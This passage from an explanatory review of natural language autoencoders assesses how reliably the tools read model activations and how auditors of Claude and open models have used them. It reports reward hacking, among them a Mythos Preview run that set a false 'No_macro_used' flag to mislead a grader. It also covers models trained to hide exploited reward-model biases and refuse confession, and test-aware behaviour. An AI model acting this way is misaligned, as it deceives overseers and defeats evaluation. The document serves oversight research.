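|---|---|---|---|
| "Some direction" | anywhere | 0 | 2 |
| "East or west" | east or west | 0 | 2 |
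| "North or east" | north or east | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "North" | east | 1 | 0 |

In the earlier example, "east or west" is correct but adds nothing to the verbalizer's score. The formula can also reward false information. A verbalizer that writes "north" whenever the activation points east gets a perfect score, even though it is wrong every time.

A real verbalizer is unlikely to swap words so neatly, because both networks start as language models that use English normally and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a verbalizer that started from implausible statements. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, even though 99.3 percent of the statements it then produced were judged implausible.

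### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the reconstruction score depends on individual claims, using 1,517 specific claims from a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited explanation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original explanations scored 0.84. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 for only 4.2 percent of the claims, by more than 0.05 for 2.1 percent, and by more than 0.10 for 1.6 percent.

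These figures are lower bounds, because the test can miss claims that do reflect the activation. In a related control, Dingeto used a topic that the activation was sure to encode, and reconstruction picked it out only 28 percent of the time. An explanation may also mention the same thing several times, so the reconstructor can still use the other mentions when one changes. Careless editing, however, can inflate the figures. When Dingeto tried a different model as the editor, about a third of its edits were invalid, mostly because they changed more than the intended claim. This made the share of claims that seemed to matter about seven times as large.

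Specific claims do seem to affect reconstruction when they are changed together. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a natural language autoencoder trained for a larger Qwen model, which reached an FVE of 0.41. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.07. Yet the source text did not support about 90 percent of the original specifics.

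A false detail can help the reconstructor by pointing to the right subject, as "Portugal" might when the subject is Latin America. In one of the forum author's examples, "Bing Maps" became a payment company and "Redmond" became "Austin". One such change usually leaves the theme intact, but several can replace it with another.

The deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this interpretation. Deleting true claims raised the error most, but deleting false claims related to the text also raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike. In their view, the score reflects how close a claim is to the subject, and true claims do best because they are closest on average. The results are too noisy to settle the matter, and they cover only claims about the input text.

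### Choosing between a true and a false account

Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could choose between competing explanations of the same activation. The reconstructor turned each explanation into an activation, and the explanation whose result was closer to the target's real activation won. In each of 40 conversations, the verbalizer's explanation was compared with eight explanations of other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies of itself in which one claim had been changed. The 95 percent interval was 47 to 73 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Copies with two or four changed claims were about as hard to reject.

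In one copy, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Geometry helps to explain why such a change has so little effect. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error is about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

The increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average Denamganaï measured for copies with one claim changed to a false one. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

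This test is weaker because Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's original explanation as true. When Lek and colleagues checked a released verbalizer for the same model on other texts, the source contradicted or did not support 93 percent of its claims. Many of the changes in Denamganaï's test may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, leaving no true version for any method to pick out. A fairer test would change only claims that researchers had already confirmed.

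The perfect result against other conversations is also weak evidence that the explanations are true, since a rough summary is enough to tell one conversation from another. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* mentions an experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions from the text, without the activation. The reconstructor did about as well with these as with the verbalizer's explanations. If that result holds generally, a good score doesn't even show that the writer of an explanation had access to the activation.

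### Private codes

A false word can also help reconstruction if the two networks have learned to use it as a private code, for example if the verbalizer writes "north" to signal "east". Dingeto looked for such codes using small target language models trained on 120,000 stories generated from templates, so every fact was available for comparison. In one set, each story named a character, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the object but before the activity, when the target had not yet processed the last two facts.

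One explanation scored 0.94 despite being mostly wrong:

| Part of the story | True value | Verbalizer's claim | Drop in score when the claim changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on three false words and hardly on the one true word. It relied most on the activity, which the target could not have predicted.

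Codes like these developed in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto then switched to a reconstructor trained separately, without this verbalizer's text. In the parts of the story with codes, the reconstruction had depended on 53 to 89 percent of the claims. With the independent reconstructor, this fell to between 8 and 23 percent, while true claims still mattered. The false words were therefore mostly useful to the network trained alongside the verbalizer.

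Tests on larger models have found little sign of codes in the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite explanations without changing their meaning, and compared the effect with that of substituting an explanation of another conversation. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as the substitution did. However, one rewrite in 20 moved it more than 25 percent as far, and reading the text gave no clue which ones would. The outside model belonged to the same Qwen family as the verbalizer, so the two may share some tendencies.

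These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording. They are less suited to detecting the kind of code in the Mia example, because a good paraphrase or translation keeps the false content. A reconstructor that had learned to treat "market" as a signal could probably treat the French "marché" the same way.

An independent reconstructor is a better test for such codes. In an experiment that Denamganaï summarises, Audrey Anurin gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the switch reduced performance by the equivalent of 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Part of this loss could come from private codes, and part from ordinary differences between the models.

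### Why the rate of false claims stayed flat for Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that training might make false claims rarer, because deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Instead, the rate of false claims stayed flat. No experiment has established why, but the reason may be that a single claim has so little effect on the error. In Denamganaï's measurements, changing one claim raised the error from 22 to about 22.06 degrees. The squared distance, which training minimises, rose from 0.1456 to 0.1464, or about half of one percent. Correcting "copyright" to "trademark" would therefore barely improve the verbalizer's training result. The penalty for drifting also keeps the verbalizer close to what it learned in the warm start, which probably included inventing details.

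This would explain a flat rate, but not the rise that Lek and colleagues found in three open models. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured confabulation. Their index is

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R}{R_0} + \frac{D}{D_0}\right)$$

where $R$ is the share of claims that the source contradicts or does not support, $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and $R_0$ and $D_0$ are their values after the warm start. Suppose that unsupported claims rise from 73 to 84 percent and defects from 0.7 to 1.6 per explanation. The index rises to about 1.7, mostly because of the defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured writing quality separately.

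Measurement doesn't explain everything, because the share of unsupported claims also rose in the open models. These models are probably much smaller than the Claude models, and their warm start used descriptions written by a Qwen model instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The two teams also used different judges. Running one judge on both sets of explanations would help separate these causes.

Explanations can be informative even when most of their claims lack support. Lek and colleagues measured how informative explanations were at different points in their own training runs. They paired similar texts and wrote a question that the two texts answered differently. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question might be who lent the book. A language model then chose between the two answers after reading only the explanation. The typical probability it gave to the right answer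 rose from 60–67 percent after the warm start to 68–82 percent later in training, even though more of the explanations' claims lacked support by then.

### Changing the reward

As a remedy, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction. The verbalizer learned to raise its training score by merging and rearranging sentences, but the share of specific claims that affected the reconstruction did not change. Having a judge pick the most truthful of five explanations reduced the rate of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent.

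Rewarding truth directly works better than rewarding reconstruction alone, at least for claims that software can check. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, the share of names and numbers found in the source rose from 12 to 42 percent, while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Explanations can therefore become much more accurate while reconstruction stays about the same. The check counted only exact matches, and the experiment used only one model.

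Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to solve the problem with "east or west" by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. Suppose the activation points east, at (1, 0), and noise moves it to (0.55, 0.5), roughly midway between east and north. If the noise typically shifts each coordinate by 0.6, the best estimate without an explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "east or west" rules out north, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.008. Over the full range of noise levels, the reward for the explanation is about $\ln 2$, the information gained by ruling out half of the possibilities.

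In training, this kept the share of unsupported claims near or below its level after the warm start, and writing defects increased by about 0.3 per explanation instead of 0.7 to 1.0. In two of the three models, the explanations were slightly worse for predicting the target's behaviour. Most claims still lacked support. The reward still doesn't depend on truth, so a verbalizer that consistently wrote "north" for "east" would get the full reward.

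### Changing the target

Dingeto argues that part of the problem lies in the activations. In the released Qwen autoencoder, linear probes recovered specific facts with only about 6 percent accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with 18 percent for the general subject. A verbalizer can't reliably recover a name that the activation doesn't contain.

The proposed solution, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the target to keep chosen facts readable. During the target's training, small linear predictors try to read those facts from its activations, and the target learns to minimise

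$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets how much that error counts. In the artificial stories, RECAP raised the language loss by only 0.001. New verbalizers trained on these targets described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

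The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, with 64 chosen words. The task was to report which of these words had appeared recently in the text:

| | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer's reported words that were really there | 6% | 44% |
| Words present that the verbalizer reported | 7% | 29% |
| New probe scores a true claim above a false one | 82% | 96% |

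The language loss rose by about 0.01, within the margin of error. With 512 chosen words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20. RECAP reduced this problem but did not remove it, because the reconstruction still depended on many false words. Even with RECAP, a probe was more reliable than the verbalizer's text.

RECAP also has to remain part of training. Most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP covers only facts that developers choose in advance and have labels for. Developers can label whether a word appeared in a text, but they have no comparable labels for whether the target believed it was being tested. A readable fact may also play no part in the target's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen facts, the target's behaviour barely changed.

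### Testing the claim on the target

Šekrst and Geld recommend testing claims about an activation's role by intervening on the target model. The auditor edits the claim in the explanation, then has the reconstructor turn the original and edited explanations into activations. If the two activations are the same, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If they differ, the auditor can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether the target's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

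Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then added the resulting difference to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. About half the time, Opus ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though some of these lines were garbled. This result is much better evidence that the activation influences the rhyme than the reconstruction score is. It is weaker evidence that the activation contains a plan, because the edit might have the same effect if the activation contained only a simple tendency to write "rabbit".

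## What auditors have concluded with these tools

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in early 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several puzzles from that audit, what the verbalizer wrote about each, and how they checked what it wrote.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to explain the switch, because the explanations referred to Russian at tokens before it, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

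The researchers then searched the explanations of five conversations for language names. Each conversation had switched to a different language. References to that language appeared well before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not have produced this pattern.

The explanations described the user as someone whose real first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is the audit's best-supported finding because the examples exist whether or not the verbalizer's explanations were accurate. Retraining the model without these examples would show whether they caused the behaviour.

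### A calculator with the wrong answer

In another test, Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Opus had instructions to report results accurately, so an auditor might suspect dishonesty.

According to the explanations, Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and relied on that answer instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph from circuit tracing. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, that feature outweighed another for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result.

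The graph supports this account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether Opus meant to deceive the user. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that Opus registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to hide it. They rely on the absence of earlier mentions, but verbalizers omit a great deal.

Auditors might also have guessed the causes of these behaviours without an NLA. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four of the published cases to two older Claude models without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. The table shows how many of ten attempts included the published cause.

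| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In the last case, Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 although its own working gave 24, because it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer. Both older models finished training before the NLA results appeared, so they could not have recalled them. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and their wording may have helped. Even so, the NLA's main contribution in these cases was probably to single out one of several plausible hypotheses.

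### Changing a belief by editing its description

Auditors can also test an explanation by editing it and steering the target with the result, as in the experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse". If $\Delta$ is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original explanations, the target's activation $h$ becomes

$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

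The researchers choose $\alpha$, which sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. "Rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, which made the added vector half as long as the activation. Even then, fewer than 80 percent of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house".

They also replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation, but this had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme. The plan may also be stored at other tokens or layers, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used a layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

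In a second experiment, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number. The explanations described the model as knowing that even numbers earned a reward and suspecting a test.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered Opus with the difference between the original and edited versions, at a single token of the system prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. The mouse experiment might have worked only by making the word "mouse" more likely. This edit didn't add a request for odd numbers, so the result is better evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the model's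 answer.

However, a random vector is an easy baseline, as the GPT-2 experiments on SAE errors showed. A harder test would reverse some unrelated word in the explanation. The behaviour also changes with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues struggled to reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

They studied this toy problem because of a more serious case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The explanations described this as a trick to mislead the grader. Anyone reading the script can see that the value is wrong, but the evidence for the motive comes from the verbalizer. The experiment with even numbers shows that an NLA can detect beliefs about rewards in a different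 model, which makes the explanation more credible but does not confirm it.

### Measuring suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, so they checked whether their measure rises and falls when the model's suspicion should. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each. A language model graded the descriptions, and the transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent. This agreement shows that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions were true.

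They made three comparisons:

- **Evaluations and real use.** They applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and several kinds of real traffic. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 percent) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text.
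- **Steering.** They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that did not. Adding this direction to the target's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realistic wording.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from somebody who had just run the experiment. The measure was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

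All three results went in the expected direction, but each has another possible explanation. Real traffic and rewritten prompts differ in layout from exam questions, and Devbunova's probe had learned to detect that kind of difference. A model that read only the transcripts would probably also rate the originals as more test-like. Steering avoids this problem because the prompts stay the same. But the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer might report the added concept whether or not the target had formed any belief. A useful check would be to put everyday requests into a benchmark's format and see whether the measure rises.

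In the blackmail test, the NLA measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Sampling accounts for some of this gap. If 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response discuss the suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 40 percent chance of including one of them. But the verbalizer also failed to mention a test at tokens right next to the model's written statement of suspicion, and sampling more tokens would not fix that.

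### What one flag is worth

Anthropic reports that the measure flagged 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Suppose that an auditor has a pile of transcripts, 10 percent from the benchmark and the rest from ordinary conversations. If the rate for conversations is exactly 1 percent, a flagged transcript comes from the benchmark with probability

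$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.1}{0.26 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 0.74$$

The flag raises the probability from 10 to 74 percent. If the other transcripts came from Claude Code, with its rate of 4 percent, the flag would raise it to 42 percent. Without a flag, the probability falls only slightly, to about 8 percent.

This calculation tells the auditor where a transcript came from, which the auditor usually knows already. To learn what the model believed, the auditor would need to know how often the measure flags a transcript when the model suspects a test. Call that rate $s$, and let $b$ be the share of benchmark problems on which the model does suspect one. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent,

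$$b\,s + (1-b) \times 0.01 = 0.26$$

If the measure detects every suspicion ($s = 1$), the model suspected it was being tested on about 25 percent of the problems. If the measure detects only 26 percent of suspicions, the model suspected a test on every problem. If the benchmark's format alone causes false alarms, the model may never have suspected a test.

The percentage also depends on the choice to read 50 tokens. If each token had the same independent chance of a flag, reading 10 tokens would have flagged 6 percent of the problems, and reading 200 would have flagged 70 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20 percent on an evaluation does not mean that the model believes 20 percent of the time that it is being tested.

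In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test by suppressing its internal representations of being evaluated. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore behave better when it suspects a test. But Anthropic also suggests that this suspicion may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would arise in real use too.

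Anthropic has continued to report such measurements in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and notes that these are "not always verbalized". It also reports, from its interpretability analyses, that the model is aware while taking some reckless actions that they are transgressive.

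In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic interpreted SAE output more cautiously. Features labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" were active when the model wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it didn't feel. Anthropic concluded that the features did not obviously indicate anything beyond what the text was about, though an auditor could have taken them as a sign of concealed distress.

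### Finding a hidden motive

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The researchers can then mark the auditors' answers right or wrong, which is impossible for most questions about a real model.

The best-known game uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in reward models (the models that score a chatbot's answers during training). One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is using what it learned about reward models' flaws to exploit them. Three of four human teams succeeded, and all three had access to the training data.

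In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the game to an AI agent, which won 13 percent of the time. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. SAE features and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be higher than for an unfamiliar model.

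The agents could win with an SAE whose training text included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that lacked them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on the documents may work largely as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. An auditor of a real model may not know which data to include in the SAE's training text, and a bad motive need not come from any particular document.

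They therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on general text and repeated the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, and agents without it won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read explanations of the model's response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

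Several conditions made this success easier than it would be in a real audit. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found relevant features. Reward models didn't appear in the explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer. The grader also used a revised rubric that gave more credit for evidence from the model's internals, although two of the researchers checked it against their own judgements of 22 reports.

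The source of the NLA's information is also uncertain. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. When it mentioned reward models, it may have read the idea from the activation or drawn on that earlier training, just as an activation oracle based on Qwen could reveal censored facts without any activations. Either source is enough to win the game, because the target learned the same information. But only the first would show that the target's activations represented reward models as it wrote the recipe. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving this verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku and counting how often it still mentioned the biases.

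Even with the NLA, more than four in five audits failed, and agents with the NLA did not find significantly more of the individual biases than agents without it. When agents could search only the text used in the model's first stage of training, they did well by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not improve their results.

### More models, more modest results

A single game may happen to suit one tool. *AuditBench* reduces this risk by using 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess. Before that step, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, according to the team's summary of the work.

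The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each target model and succeeded if any was right. It could always chat with the target. The table shows its average success rate when it had one tool besides chat.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
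| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target model's internals. They work by taking the model out of its usual role as an assistant. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When a tool had it write the user's messages, it wrote introductions from users who said they were Anthropic researchers, which gave the auditing agent its clue to the behavior.

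Tools that use the target's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools, while SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. On targets with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. *AuditBench* did not include an NLA.

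Some tools helped more with particular models than their averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 attempts when SAE features about AI governance guided its questions, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with helper-written prompts that forced the start of the reply, a method that used no activations.

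### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Auditors mostly want to explain behaviour that nobody implanted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a test for this called CHIVE. An AI agent looks through a target's responses to real user prompts for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

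For each edit, the question was whether it would make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. The researchers measured the answers and kept only edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 points ("yes") or at most 15 ("no"). A second model, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability of a "yes". In some runs it could also use one interpretability tool up to five times. The table shows the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5.

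| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement on a second target, Qwen3-8B, or with more tool calls. They had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

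The predictors did use what they read. In one earlier run, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of a different tool. Xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's explanations described listing famous streamers. After reading them, Opus lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

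The explanations helped in other cases. Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although that model cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. Nothing in the explanations suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so Opus lowered its probability, from 0.50 to 0.25, that the reminder would change the recommendation. The recommendation stayed the same.

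The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that did nothing, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour.

### Why the tools help in some tests and not in others

Karvonen and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to how the behaviours arose. Training a model to have a hidden quirk tends to leave unusual content in its activations, so an auditor can look for concepts that the prompt doesn't contain, such as a secret word. In CHIVE, the cause is always an ordinary-looking feature of the prompt, such as a parameter name.

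*AuditBench* partly supports this, since the same tools that helped with one way of implanting a behaviour were useless or harmful with others. But the Russian replies arose without anyone implanting them, and the NLA still gave a useful clue. "Russian" stood out because the prompt was in English and hadn't yet given a reason for it. An explanation's usefulness may therefore depend on whether it contains something that the transcript doesn't, rather than on whether somebody implanted the behaviour. CHIVE selects behaviours with clear causes in the prompt, which favours a predictor that simply reads the prompt carefully.

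The predictors in CHIVE also could not be allowed to experiment on the target, because running the edited prompt would have given them the answer. In the auditing games, agents could follow up a clue by questioning the model, and in the Claude audits the researchers searched training data and steered activations. A tool that often suggests false leads can still help an auditor who can easily rule them out. The lack of experiments may therefore explain why the tools gave no benefit in CHIVE. But Gemini did worse with the tools, which should not happen to a predictor that weighs their output correctly.

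The explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one led to the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered (3 of 479). Searching the explanations for every token raised the figure only to 1.2 percent, so the low rate was not simply due to the predictors choosing the wrong tokens. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of the edits that mattered and 30 percent of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

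This limitation applies to the blackmail test. An explanation containing "this is a safety evaluation context" may correctly report that the target represents the situation as a test, but it doesn't state that the target refrained from blackmail for that reason. The evidence from CHIVE suggests that NLA explanations rarely make such connections, though CHIVE used verbalizers for open models, and those for Claude may do better.

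*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares methods on five tests of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and cheating on programming tasks. An activation oracle for Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.796 on the same scale as CHIVE, and a stronger model that read only the transcripts scored 0.828. The best result, 0.907, came from training Qwen itself to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role, with its answers checked against what it did. The observer also depends on its training, but it has access to the whole computation instead of a few activations.

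### Claude as target, verbalizer, judge and auditor

In the Opus 4.6 study, Claude models filled nearly every role. Opus 4.6 was both the target and the starting point for the verbalizer, Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start descriptions, and Haiku 4.5 checked the claims. Claude also rewrote the evaluation prompts and judged whether the new versions were more realistic. In the auditing game, Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Haiku 3.5, and Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

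Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 system card that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave measurably better scores to transcripts they believed Claude had written. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Favouritism of that size probably matters little when judging whether an explanation mentions a benchmark.

Shared associations are a bigger problem. If the verbalizer had learned from Opus 4.5 to connect neat formatting with evaluations, a Claude model asked to make a prompt more realistic might well remove that formatting. The measure of suspicion would then fall as predicted, even if the target had never suspected a test. Because the models' agreement would come from a shared association, it should count for much less than agreement between unrelated models.

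Some findings depend more on Claude's judgement than others. Anyone can check that the faulty training examples exist, that a reply is in Russian or that a number is odd. CHIVE's negative result held when models from OpenAI and Google replaced Claude as the predictor. The claims about evaluation awareness have neither kind of support. Having a model from another family grade the explanations would test only the grading, because the verbalizer would still have learned from Claude's descriptions. A stronger test would train a second verbalizer on descriptions from an unrelated model and compare how often the two verbalizers report evaluation awareness on the same evaluations.

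The same concern applies outside interpretability. The first part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, objects that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic ran about 2,300 automated investigations of Mythos Preview. A version of Opus 4.6 conducted and scored half, and Mythos Preview itself did the other half.
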